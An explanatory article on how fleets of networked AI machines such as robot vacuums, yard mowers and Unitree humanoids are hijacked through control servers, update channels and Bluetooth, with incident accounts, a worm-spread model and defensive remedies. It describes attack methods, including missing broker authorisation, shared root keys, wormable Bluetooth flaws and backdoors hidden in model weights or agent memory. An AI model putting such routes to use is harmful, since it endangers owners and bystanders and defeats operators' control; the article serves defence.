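# Hijacking fleets of AI machines through their control networks: how orders are changed after release and why the changes are hard to remove

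## How a fleet of AI machines gets its orders

A fleet is a large number of machines that one maker or operator runs through shared infrastructure. The machines may be delivery robots, cars, drones, vacuum cleaners or software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on computers. A fleet receives its orders and software through its control network, which is made up of servers, accounts, radio links and update channels. Hijacking a fleet means gaining the power to command its machines without their owner's authority. Re-tasking means using that power to give the machines different tasks.

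In February 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that an engineer who only wanted to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. A credential is a password, token, key or certificate that proves identity to a system. His was genuine, but the servers lacked proper authorisation, the separate check on what an identified user or machine may do.

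### One order, from the screen to the wheels

An operator's screen does not usually connect straight to a machine. Between them sit a fleet-control server, which assigns jobs, and a message broker, which passes messages along. A detailed public description of this arrangement is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary standard from the German car and machine-building industries for robots that move materials around work sites. Its messages travel by MQTT, a protocol in which senders publish to named channels ("topics") and receivers subscribe to the topics that concern them. An order goes roughly like this:

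1. A dispatcher logs in and picks a job. The server checks the login and whether this person may give such orders.
2. The fleet-control server picks a robot and works out a route, as a chain of points and the stretches between them.
3. The server publishes the route to that robot's order topic, which has the robot's serial number in its name.
4. The broker forwards the message to the robot.
5. The robot checks the order and starts driving. All the while it publishes its own state (position, progress, errors) on another topic, which the server reads.

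In step 5, the robot checks whether the order is in the right format, whether it is newer than the one the robot holds, whether the starting point is within reach and whether the robot has the map. None of these checks concerns who sent the order. The standard excludes cybersecurity from its scope and leaves protection to the broker's configuration. Its passage on certificates states that the sender of an immediate command "cannot be verified".

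That division of labour is defensible, because a well-configured broker can stop one client from reading or writing on another machine's topics. DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI's broker lacked this limit. But the fleet's security then depends almost entirely on that configuration and on the login in step 1.

Disconnecting a robot does not stop it at once. The server releases a route in pieces, and a robot that loses contact keeps its order and drives to the last released point. The server can send a cancellation, but the VDA standard treats this as unreliable because wireless messages can get lost.

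### One update, along its own route

New software takes a different path, the over-the-air update, in which a maker remotely sends machines software, settings or AI model data. Much of this is firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a device. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) sets out a design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It describes how updates should work, and a given maker may do less.

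An author, usually at the manufacturer, writes the new firmware. For security, the author has no permission to load it onto the firmware server or start an update, and instead hands it to the device operator, who decides whether to deploy it. The firmware comes with a manifest, a small signed file that describes the update. Tracking software then notifies the machines, or the machines check for updates at intervals. Each machine reads the manifest, downloads the firmware and restarts into its bootloader, the small program that runs first at power-on. The bootloader checks the firmware again before running it.

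During an update, the machine has to check whether it has grounds to trust the signer, whether the file has changed since it was signed, whether the file is meant for this type of device, and whether it is older than what the machine already runs. If the new firmware fails, the bootloader needs other valid firmware to fall back on, or a way to fetch some. Either way, it needs a known-good state, which is a copy of the software (and, for an AI machine, of the settings, weights and memory) that there is sound reason to trust.

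A robot accepts an order because of the channel it came through, but it accepts an update only after checking the update's signature itself. Moran requires this because updates may travel by broadcast or through another company's distribution network, where nobody can vouch for the channel. If the maker has built the system properly, a hijacker who captures the update server still cannot install anything that isn't signed with the right key. However, the whole fleet may then depend on a single signing key.

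The machine's end of the network is also a weak spot. The operator learns which firmware version a machine runs by querying the machine, and the code that replies is most likely part of that firmware, so tampered firmware can return the expected version number. Attestation is a stronger check because it provides cryptographic evidence of what software the machine is running.

### A fleet of 10,000 robots

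Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots on city pavements. One message broker carries their orders, one update server holds their software, and every robot runs a copy of the same AI model. That would be a large fleet. For comparison, Coco Robotics, a Californian delivery firm, had built more than 1,000 robots by November 2026 (Musa, 2026, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*). But 10,000 robots is not vastly more than the number of vacuums that one engineer's token gave access to.

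Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, rents out a service that sends update jobs to fleets. According to AWS's *Specify job configurations by using the Amazon IoT Jobs API*, a job can start on at most 1,000 machines a minute, which is also the default rate. At that rate, a bad update would take ten minutes to reach the whole example fleet, not counting download and installation.

A careful operator goes slower. An example in AWS's *How job configurations work* starts at 50 machines a minute and doubles the rate after each further 1,000 machines. With the ceiling of 1,000 a minute, the five doubling stages and the final 5,000 robots take

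20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 5 ≈ 44 minutes.

Updating the first tenth of the fleet takes 20 of those minutes, so someone could notice trouble while 9,000 robots are still untouched. The service can also cancel a job automatically, for instance once 20% of finished installations have failed. These safeguards work better against accidents than attacks, because a hijacker's update that installs cleanly counts as a success, and whoever creates the job also chooses its speed.

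### Five places where a directive can sit

A directive is anything that sets what a machine does. In the example fleet it can sit at five layers.

Live commands are the orders described above: go here, wait, stop.

Stored settings, such as speed limits, maps and no-go areas, stay on the machine between orders and can override a command. Under the VDA standard, a robot whose order leads into a blocked zone must stay out. Another type of zone makes a robot carry out preset actions whenever it enters. Anyone who can edit the zones can therefore change what robots do without changing their orders.

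If a machine runs a language model, its system prompt and agent memory affect what it does. The system prompt is the standing written instructions that an operator gives the model before any user input. Agent memory is text that an AI agent saves and reads again in later sessions. Both are ordinary sentences, so they are easy to change and hard to check automatically.

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. An engineer can't look up a tendency learned in training the way they can look up a speed limit in a settings file, because the tendency isn't written on any one line.

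Firmware lies underneath, and every other layer depends on it.

The table describes the example fleet. The entries for text and weights apply if the company keeps a master copy of each on its servers.

| Layer | Who can normally change it | Time to reach the whole fleet | Survives a restart? | Survives a factory reset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live command | Dispatchers and the fleet-control server | Seconds, for connected robots | Usually not, though the server can send it again | No, with the same proviso |
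| Stored setting | Fleet engineers, and any app with write access to the cloud copy | Seconds to minutes; offline robots catch up on reconnecting | Yes | The robot's copy goes, then the cloud copy restores it |
| Written instruction or memory | Staff write the system prompt; the model writes its own memory, partly from what other people tell it | The next time each robot loads the text; private memories change one robot at a time | Yes | The robot's copy goes; a server copy comes back |
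| Model weights | The maker's machine-learning team, through the update server | 10 to 44 minutes to notify, plus a long download | Yes | The factory version returns, then the server installs the latest one |
| Firmware | The author and the operator together, with the signing key | 10 to 44 minutes to notify, plus download and restart | Yes | Often: the firmware contains the code that performs the reset |

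Download time matters most for weights, because the files are big. Transferring a 5-gigabyte model to a robot over a 20-megabit-per-second mobile connection alone takes about 33 minutes.

After a factory reset, the server can automatically restore a machine's software and settings. AWS describes a standing job that reinstalls the latest software version on any machine that a reset has returned to version 1. AWS also keeps a "shadow" of each machine in the cloud, a record that includes the state an app has requested for the machine. When the machine reconnects, it receives this record and adjusts its settings to match. Operators want these features, but if a hijacker has altered the copy on the server, a freshly reset robot will download the altered version when it reconnects, so resetting the robots achieves little until someone cleans the server.

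Someone who controls only the top layer may also be able to change the layers below it. For example, the immediate commands in the VDA standard include ones that make a robot download a new map or replace its security certificates.

Thousands of software agents may call a single copy of a model on a provider's server. If they do, changing the model's weights affects all of them at once. Restarting or resetting an agent does not change the weights, because they are stored on the server.

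### Why makers share one network, and what it costs them

The most obvious reason to update robots over a network is to save labour. If a technician needed 15 minutes to update each robot by hand, the example fleet would take 2,500 hours, or about 312 eight-hour days. The update server starts the same job on every robot in under an hour. This matters as much for security as for money, because a robot stays vulnerable until the repair arrives. Moran calls automatic updates key to any scalable way of fixing vulnerabilities. Some machines are also in places where a visit would cost too much to be worthwhile.

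The other reason is learning. When a robot meets an unfamiliar kind of kerb, it can send a recording to the maker. The maker trains the next model on recordings from the whole fleet and sends that model to every robot, so each one benefits from recordings of situations it has never met.

By running its 10,000 robots on one network, the company gives up independence between them. Suppose each robot instead had a separate control system with a 1% chance of being hijacked in a given year. The company should expect to lose 100 robots a year, and it would hardly ever lose more than 130. If the single network has the same 1% chance, the expected loss is still 100 a year, but on average the company loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 robots in the other. The 1% is invented, but any small figure gives the same pattern. Spare robots and insurance can absorb a steady trickle of losses,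 but neither helps much when every robot in every city has the wrong orders on the same day. A shared model creates the same risk, because an input that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sharing. A shared network can have a full-time security team, which 10,000 separate networks could not each have, so a hijack may be far less likely on the shared one. That seems a good enough reason for makers to keep sharing, although the lower chance of a hijack does not reduce the loss if one happens.

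### Who the hijackers might be

The most useful way to classify hijackers is by what they start with. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, which outlines a risk-assessment guide from the US standards agency, lists individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states, with separate entries for trusted and privileged insiders. For a fleet, four types cover most hijackers.

An outsider has no authority over the fleet, so they have to find a missing check or steal a credential. A customer counts as an outsider, despite holding a valid credential for one machine.

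An insider already has credentials, so a login check won't stop them. Limits on what each employee may do hinder an insider, as does requiring a second person's approval.

A supplier may host the broker, build a component or train the model. It works at layers the operator seldom inspects, and it may have remote access by contract. Using that access becomes a hijack only when the supplier goes beyond what the owner has agreed to.

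A state can act through any of the others by recruiting an employee, paying outsiders or pressuring a company within its reach. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) describes insiders at third-party firms as an underestimated threat, particularly where the firm is foreign-owned or works under a foreign intelligence service. It adds that malicious insiders may have created the weaknesses they later exploit. The finding is expert judgement drawn from workshops and tabletop exercises, not a count of cases.

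The ICANN outline also lists erroneous actions, and the case of the vacuum engineer shows why. He meant no harm, but an attacker could have used the same access.

### Botnets, and why a fleet hijacker may not need one

A fleet operator already has many machines under one command, but an attacker on ordinary computers has to assemble them by planting malicious software on one computer after another. Sometimes the attacker uses a worm, which spreads from machine to machine without human action, as Conficker did among Windows computers from 2008. The resulting set of compromised machines is called a botnet, and the channel through which the attacker sends them orders is called command and control. This channel often runs through a central server, which the authorities can seize. Some botnets instead pass orders from machine to machine, and use digital signatures so that only someone with the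 attacker's key can issue them.

Someone who captures a fleet's control network doesn't need to install a foreign program on any robot, because the broker already reaches every robot and the robots already act on what it delivers. A search for malicious files may therefore find nothing.

That power lasts only as long as the hijacker controls the network, which is a reason to leave a backdoor. A backdoor can be hidden access to a device, or hidden behaviour in an AI model that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. A reset and a clean server may remove a backdoor in the settings, but one in the model's weights can stay in the robots for as long as the company uses that model.

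## Limiting who can command the machines through the shared server

An operator who wants to keep sole command of a fleet should start by listing everyone and everything that can send it an order, and then restrict each of them to the machines they need. Suppose the company with 10,000 delivery robots runs them in 20 cities, with 500 in each. Its list might look like this:

| Who or what connects | Robots it needs to reach | What it needs to do |
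|---|---|---|
| A robot's own certificate | Itself | Read its orders and report its state |
| A customer's app | The robot carrying that customer's parcel, until delivery | Open the lid |
| A partner, such as a supermarket | None directly | Request deliveries, which the company's server turns into orders |
| A dispatcher | The 500 in one city | Send, hold and stop robots |
| A support engineer's repair tool | One at a time, while a fault report is open | Run diagnostics, restart the robot |
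| The fleet-control server | All 10,000 | Send all routine orders |

Staff and support tools are probably the easiest entries to leave out, because customers never see them. They also tend to reach the most machines.

### Authentication without authorisation

Authentication is the check on who is calling. A server that lacks authorisation can authenticate every caller correctly and still let each of them command every machine. With a message broker like the example fleet's, it happens as follows:

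1. A robot or an app connects to the broker and presents its credential.
2. The broker confirms that the credential is genuine. This is authentication, and it works.
3. The caller asks to read some topics. The broker should compare the request with a list of what this caller may read. If the list doesn't exist, or allows everything, the broker accepts the request. MQTT lets one request cover many topics at once, so the caller may now be reading the whole fleet's messages.
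4. Those messages contain the machines' serial numbers.
5. The caller uses a serial number to publish an order to another machine's topic. The broker should check this request too. If it doesn't, it forwards the order, and the machine carries it out.

Permission to read traffic on the shared server is separate from permission to send commands to the machines, and an operator has to restrict both. Keeping serial numbers secret is a poor substitute, since anyone who can read the traffic can collect them.

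Encryption also doesn't restrict what callers can do once the broker lets them in. DJI said it had always encrypted the traffic between its vacuums and its servers. DroneXL accepted this but called it beside the point, because encryption protects messages on their way to and from the broker, which was passing readable messages to any caller it had let in.

### What the vacuum researchers tested

Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer with the games controller, had a token for one DJI Romo vacuum, but in nine minutes his program collected over 100,000 messages from other people's machines, according to DroneXL. From Barcelona, he could find a particular vacuum by its serial number, see that it was cleaning with 80% of its battery left, and produce an accurate floor plan of the home. He could also see DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

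About 7,000 vacuums reported to him. He tried the remote control and live camera with a friend, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. The published accounts don't describe a test in which thousands of vacuums obeyed a command, so his control of the whole fleet is an inference, though a reasonable one.

According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, an internal review found the fault in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. DJI repaired it with two patches, on 8 and 10 February, without owners having to do anything. The first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. About half an hour after DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue, Azdoufal showed a reporter thousands of robots still reporting in, including The Verge's review unit. An operator should therefore retest the fault with an ordinary customer's credential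 before announcing a repair.

Azdoufal also found that an owner could view their own Romo's camera stream without entering the security PIN. DJI had fixed this flaw by late February and confirmed paying $30,000 to a researcher for one discovery, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

In July 2026 the same kind of fault came to light in a much larger fleet. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and extracted its certificate, which required physical access to the machine. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares each vacuum's cloud record to a private inbox. SharkNinja, the maker, had set permissions so broadly that anyone with one vacuum's certificate could put commands in other vacuums' inboxes. The vacuums would run those commands with full administrative rights.

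The researcher tested the attack only on machines they had bought. They used the first vacuum's certificate to take over a second vacuum of a different model and get a live picture from its camera. They also monitored one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that they counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, of which 673,816 (44%) returned a reply linked to the command function.

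Neither number is a count of hijacked vacuums. A reply suggests that a machine has the command function, but it doesn't prove that a stranger's command would have run or that the machine's own certificate could command others. Certificate permissions varied, and CyberInsider (2026) reported that another Shark vacuum, on older firmware, had stricter ones. But an attacker would have needed only one certificate with broad permissions to reach every vulnerable vacuum in the region. tokay0 thought the number of affected machines was very large but hard to estimate.

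SharkNinja fixed the problem in the cloud on 20 July, a week after tokay0 published the findings. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, as of December 2026, there was no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw. It also reports that the robot maker Unitree added a missing ownership check to its own cloud service in July.

In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Rogerson (2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with permission to find their faults), who pointed out that several modest weaknesses had combined in the Shark case. He said that the certificate was too easy to extract from the vacuum, that the cloud allowed it to be used to reach other machines, and that those machines ran any command they received. Separate tests of the firmware and the cloud might each have found only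 a limited problem.

### Yarbo's shared password

Yarbo makes 200-pound yard robots that mow grass and clear snow. Its cloud lacked the same authorisation check, so it did not limit which robots a login could command. *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats this as separate from a second flaw, which was that Yarbo's phone apps contained the same broker login for all users and devices. Anyone who took the app apart could extract that login.

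Yarbo needed both to remove the shared login and to add the authorisation check. Without the check, any customer's own login would still have reached every robot, as CISA points out. The check alone would not have been enough either, because the broker had no sound way to tell apart callers who all used the same login.

Every Yarbo robot also had the same root password, which gives full control of the robot's computer. Owners could change it, but the next firmware update changed it back. The password worked together with a remote-support channel that owners could not turn off. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, the public record of that flaw, says the channel survived a factory reset.

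Andreas Makris, the researcher who found the flaws, demonstrated them to the journalist Hollister (*A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, 2026). Hollister watched him take over a robot in New York State from thousands of miles away. Later, with an owner's permission, Hollister lay down in front of a mower in California, and Makris drove it onto him from Germany, in reverse and with the blades off. Makris also said he could remotely cancel an emergency stop after someone had pressed the button on the machine.

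Makris was tracking over 11,000 robots worldwide, while WFMD, a US radio station, reported that roughly 6,000 were affected. He demonstrated control of only a few, and his ability to control the rest is inferred from the shared credentials and the missing check. CISA had received no reports of attackers exploiting the flaws.

Yarbo (2026) accepted that the core findings were accurate. It temporarily shut off the support channel and reset the root passwords. Its later progress update describes a rule that lets people and devices send commands only to machines they own or have explicit permission to use. Each robot now has a unique certificate, which it uses to get temporary credentials each time it connects.

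Yarbo kept its remote support channel but said that staff would need the owner's authorisation and that it would log who connected, why, when and under which work order. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) praised the response overall but objected that owners still couldn't opt out of the channel. That objection seems fair for a household mower. A company that runs its own delivery robots has a better reason to keep one, because it owns the machines and needs to repair them.

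### Staff accounts that reach everything

Good customer permissions don't help much if a staff account can bypass them. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry says he first looked for a way to unlock other people's cars through Subaru's customer app, but its authorisation worked well. In November 2024 he and Shubham Shah turned to the website where Subaru employees managed Starlink, the company's connected-car service. The site would reset an employee's password without checking that the employee had made the request. It also asked for a second proof of identity at login, but only the web page enforced this, not the server.

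One employee's account then gave them access to Subaru customers and connected cars across the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate a car, and see where it had been over the past year. With a friend's consent, they added themselves as an authorised user of her car and unlocked it, and she received no notification.

Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it, and Curry disclosed it in January 2025. He found no sign of malicious use. The fix closed a way for outsiders to get into an employee's account, but a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password wouldn't need the flaw. Curry worried more that employees had such broad access as a normal part of their jobs, which makes misuse hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

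### One rule, and 1 robot or 10,000

If a thief steals one of the 10,000 delivery robots and extracts its certificate, one permission rule at the broker determines what the thief can do with that certificate.

If the broker limits each robot to topics that contain its own serial number, the thief can command only the robot they have already stolen. A rule that lets each robot use any robot's topics would let the thief command 10,000. The two rules may differ by only a few characters in the broker's settings, and every robot works normally under both, so nobody is likely to notice the mistake during routine operation.

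The broad rule also gets more dangerous as the fleet grows. Suppose that any given robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of having its certificate extracted, independently of the others. With the narrow rule, the company should expect to lose control of one robot a year. With the broad rule, a single theft is enough to lose the fleet, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

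With 50,000 robots, the chance would be over 99%. Under the narrow rule, that larger fleet would lose about five robots a year, the same share as before. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the reasoning holds for any fleet whose machines stand in streets, gardens and living rooms, where strangers or buyers can open them up.

An engineer can easily test for this by connecting with one robot's certificate and trying to read from another robot and send it a harmless command. The broker should refuse both. Repeating the test with ordinary customer accounts, dispatchers' logins and support tools covers most of the list of callers. These tests would probably have exposed the fault at DJI, SharkNinja and Yarbo before any outsider did.

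### What the other limits add, and what they cost

The narrow rule does little to restrict callers who need many robots for their work. Suppose someone steals a dispatcher's login and uses it unnoticed for an eight-hour night shift. With no limits, the thief could command all 10,000 robots. The table shows what each remedy alone would change, using illustrative thresholds.

| Remedy | What the thief can command | Main cost to the operator |
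|---|---|---|
| Per-machine permissions, here one city per dispatcher | 500 robots | Someone has to update the rules whenever robots or staff move, and a mistake blocks real work |
| Credentials that expire after an hour | 10,000 robots, for an hour at most | Callers must keep renewing, so a failure of the server that issues credentials can halt the fleet |
| A second person's approval for orders to more than 50 robots in a day | 50 robots | Delay, and extra staff on every shift |
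| A limit of 100 robots an hour per dispatcher | 800 robots by morning | Honest mass orders slow down too |
| Four separate regional servers | 2,500 robots | Four sets of equipment, accounts and rules to maintain |

Per-machine permissions should come first because they directly fix the missing check at DJI, SharkNinja and Yarbo. Most of the work is keeping accurate records of who owns or looks after each machine.

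Short-lived credentials seem to offer weaker protection. Azdoufal collected his 100,000 messages in nine minutes, so a credential that lasts an hour gives a prepared attacker plenty of time. Someone who extracts a robot's permanent certificate may also be able to keep renewing the temporary credentials until the operator revokes the certificate. Expiry mainly helps by making old copies useless, such as a password in a former employee's notes or a token in a forgotten log file. Revocation works better when each machine has its own credential. Yarbo planned to make each one separately revocable, so that it could cut off a compromised robot without disconnecting the others.

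If a two-person rule covers only orders addressed to the whole fleet, a thief can get around it by sending 10,000 separate orders, one to each robot. The server therefore has to count how many robots an account has commanded over a period. It also has to enforce the approval itself, because a check in the web page can be bypassed, as Subaru's portal showed. Having one more person available round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four full-time jobs, but the added cost is much lower for a company that already has two people on each shift.

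Emergency stops are harder to restrict. If a faulty order is sending robots into traffic, an operator should be able to stop them without waiting for a colleague's approval. But an attacker can also misuse a stop, for example by leaving thousands of robots blocking pavements and crossings. A sensible compromise is to let one person stop the robots in one city but require two people to stop the whole fleet, provided the second person can respond within about a minute.

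Rate limits mostly give the operator more time to respond. If commands can reach only 100 robots an hour, someone who notices the theft after 30 minutes has about 50 robots to deal with. But under the same limit, a single dispatcher would need five hours to bring in a city's 500 robots before a storm. The operator therefore needs a faster route for emergencies, and the two-person rule is a good safeguard for it. The person restrained by a limit should not be the one who sets it, so the creator of an update job should not choose its speed.

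Regional servers still help when the other checks fail, because a mistake in one region's rules does not give access to the others. In the Shark case a certificate worked only within its own region, but this gave little protection because one region held more than 1.5 million serial numbers. Staff accounts have to be separated too, or one login will work in every region, as the employee's account did at Subaru. Each additional server also needs every repair, and some may get it late, as happened with DJI's first patch.

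The example fleet could reasonably combine per-machine permissions for everyone with rate limits and two-person approval for the few accounts that need to reach more than one city. Regional servers make sense if the company already needs them for speed or legal reasons. Otherwise, their cost is hard to justify for 10,000 robots.

### The case for central control

In these cases, the shared server also made the repairs easier, which counts against removing it altogether. SharkNinja could correct the permissions for its whole fleet without touching the vacuums, and DJI did much the same. Owners got the repair even if they had never heard of the flaw or had ignored the warning emails.

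Repairs on the machines are slower and less certain than repairs on the server. CISA said that Yarbo's server-side check would take effect with no action from users, but the robots' firmware needed an update to fix its flaws. Yarbo had to ask owners who kept their robots offline to connect them long enough to receive the update. Some of those owners had presumably disconnected their robots because of the flaws.

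In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile-data connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile carrier protected the cars at once by blocking the route on its own network. But the faulty software was still in each car, and replacing it required a USB stick or a visit to a dealer.

With central repair, owners have to wait for the company to fix the flaw. tokay0 says they reported the Shark flaw on 1 March, more than four months before the repair. In the meantime, owners could not correct the cloud permissions themselves and could only switch off remote control or disconnect the vacuum.

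Wilmot (2026) reported in October, in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, that a new setting lets the Romo 2 keep working offline. A hijacker on the server can't command an offline vacuum, but the maker can't send it software fixes either. That may be worthwhile for a vacuum that cleans the same rooms every day. A delivery company can't keep its robots offline, because they need new orders from the server for every trip.

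## Closing the short-range and machine-to-machine routes

Even an offline robot may accept orders from a nearby phone, a handheld remote or another robot. These routes bypass the server's permissions. An attacker who uses them can usually reach only a few robots, unless the robots pass the attack to each other.

### Ways in that bypass the server

A new robot needs a Wi-Fi password before it can contact its maker's server. Many robots receive the network's name and password over Bluetooth from the owner's phone, a few metres away. If the maker leaves this set-up channel on afterwards so that owners can change networks, anyone within range can try to connect.

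A robot on a local Wi-Fi network is vulnerable if it trusts every other machine on that network. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes this flaw in the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree. The Go2's internal programs exchange messages through a system called DDS, and the robot also accepted these messages from any machine on the network without a login. An attacker could send a message that stored a program on the robot and linked it to a button on the handheld controller. The link survived restarts, according to *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports an open administration panel on a Ghost Robotics robot dog.

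The Go2 attack needed someone to press the button, so it could not spread by itself as a worm does. In a worm attack, each compromised robot searches for others in range, logs in to them and copies the attacker's program across. This works only if the compromised robot has, or can get, the credential that the next robot requires.

Most of the public evidence concerns Unitree. One reason is that its robots are affordable and easy for researchers to buy, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Other makers' robots may be no safer. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that the security firm Darknavy needed only an hour to take control of a robot dog from Deep Robotics.

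### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025, Kevin Finisterre and Andreas Makris, who later found the Yarbo flaws, published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1 humanoid to the affected models.

The robots all encrypted their set-up messages with the same key, which Makris had made public in July. The login check only looked for a fixed word, also the same on every robot. The set-up program didn't check that the Wi-Fi details were only a name and a password, so an attacker could disguise commands as them and the robot would run the commands with root access. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) points out that a proper login would have blocked strangers but still let any legitimate user gain root access.

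The researchers called the flaw "wormable", which seems right because every robot held the key that the other robots would accept. However, their published demonstration only made a robot reboot. Makris said an attacker could instead hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and block new firmware.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. According to AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that it stopped responding that month. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates still left the flaw in place. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026), published in May 2026, includes a photo of the YouTuber Benn Jordan running commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password, so at least one dog probably still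 had a flaw of this kind.

### The 39C3 talk, December 2025

In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented attacks on the G1 through Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and the radio link to its handheld remote. They gave the presentation at 39C3, the 2025 edition of the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany.

heise online's *39C3* reports that the radio link had no encryption and that its main barrier was a two-byte value. Two bytes allow only 65,536 possibilities, so the researchers could try them all. In a recorded demonstration they controlled a G1 without ever having had physical access to it or its pairing password. Qu had also taken over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter, according to Qiao. After about a minute the robot stopped responding to its own controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

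Unitree replied that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware, which leaves existing owners without a repair. Qiao reported that the company had set up a security department in the second half of 2025.

Qu and colleagues also combined a flaw in Unitree's cloud with one in the robot's AI agent to take over any G1 connected to the internet. They say over 50,000 G1s have been sold, but heise online describes a botnet of thousands of robots as only theoretically possible.

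By then there was some evidence that one robot could infect another directly. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a compromised robot used short-range radio to infect a second robot that was not connected to any network.

### UniBLEed, August 2026

On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, who had worked on the Go2 flaw, published UniBLEed, a Bluetooth attack on the G1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the affected model as the G1 EDU, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. Laflamme's title refers to "any" G1, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) treats any effect on other G1 models as unconfirmed.

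The robot gave an encrypted copy of its key to any device in range, without requiring Bluetooth pairing, the step in which two devices agree to trust each other. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. An attacker with the key could log in to the Wi-Fi set-up, where a missing length check let them run commands as root.

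UniPwn relied on one key for the whole fleet, but this attack needed each robot's own key. Separate keys should have made a worm much harder to build, but they gave little more protection than a shared one because the cloud would decrypt any robot's key for any account.

Laflamme tested the attack's spread on two G1 robots in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the claim that the attack could continue from robot to robot indefinitely, which a test on two robots can't establish. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, is more cautious and says it is unclear how far a chain reaction would reach in the real world.

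Unitree responded much better than it had to UniPwn. It added the ownership check to its cloud in July, about two months after Laflamme reported the flaw, and paid him $5,000 for his findings. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

The new check blocks the attack in the form Laflamme demonstrated, but it doesn't fix the flaws in the robots' software. The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixes them. As of 27 August, the attack still worked for someone who already had a robot's key or an account bound to that robot. If a company binds all the robots in a warehouse to one account, a thief with that login could presumably still get every robot's key.

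Laflamme also found a way to gain root access from the local network without a login, which the cloud check does not prevent. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) records this flaw separately. The G1 provides its own Wi-Fi access point, and *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) notes that an attacker could get in through it or by cable.

Root access lets an attacker change a robot's instructions at every layer, from live commands to firmware. Laflamme's examples include replacing the onboard AI models and disabling collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds.

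### How fast a worm might spread

Two robots are too few to show how fast a worm would move through a warehouse. A simple model borrowed from the study of epidemics gives a rough idea:

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−bt))

I(t) is the number of compromised robots after t hours, starting from one compromised robot. N is the total number of robots, and e is the constant 2.718 (rounded). The spread rate, b, is the number of robots that one compromised robot takes over per hour while almost all the others are still clean.

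The formula assumes that robots meet at random. Each compromised robot makes b attempts an hour, and a share (N − I)/N of those attempts reach a clean robot, so the number of compromised robots grows by bI(N − I)/N an hour. Growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as clean robots run out.

Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots and b = 0.5 per hour, an invented value at which each compromised robot initially needs about two hours per victim. The worm controls half the robots when (N − 1)e^(−bt) = 1, which gives

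t = ln(49) / 0.5 ≈ 7.8 hours.

After four hours the worm has infected only six or seven robots, but after twelve it has infected about 45. If it started at 8 p.m., an engineer who noticed it at midnight could still save most of the robots in the warehouse, but one who arrived at 8 a.m. would find very few uninfected.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. All rows except the last use the formula.

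| Situation | Time until the worm has half the vulnerable robots |
|---|---|
| 50 robots, b = 0.5 per hour | 7.8 hours |
| The same, with b = 1 per hour | 3.9 hours |
| 500 robots, b = 0.5 per hour | 12.4 hours |
| 50 robots, of which 20 run firmware without the flaw | 11.2 hours, for 15 of the other 30 |
| 50 robots in a row, each able to reach only the next | About 48 hours, starting from one end |

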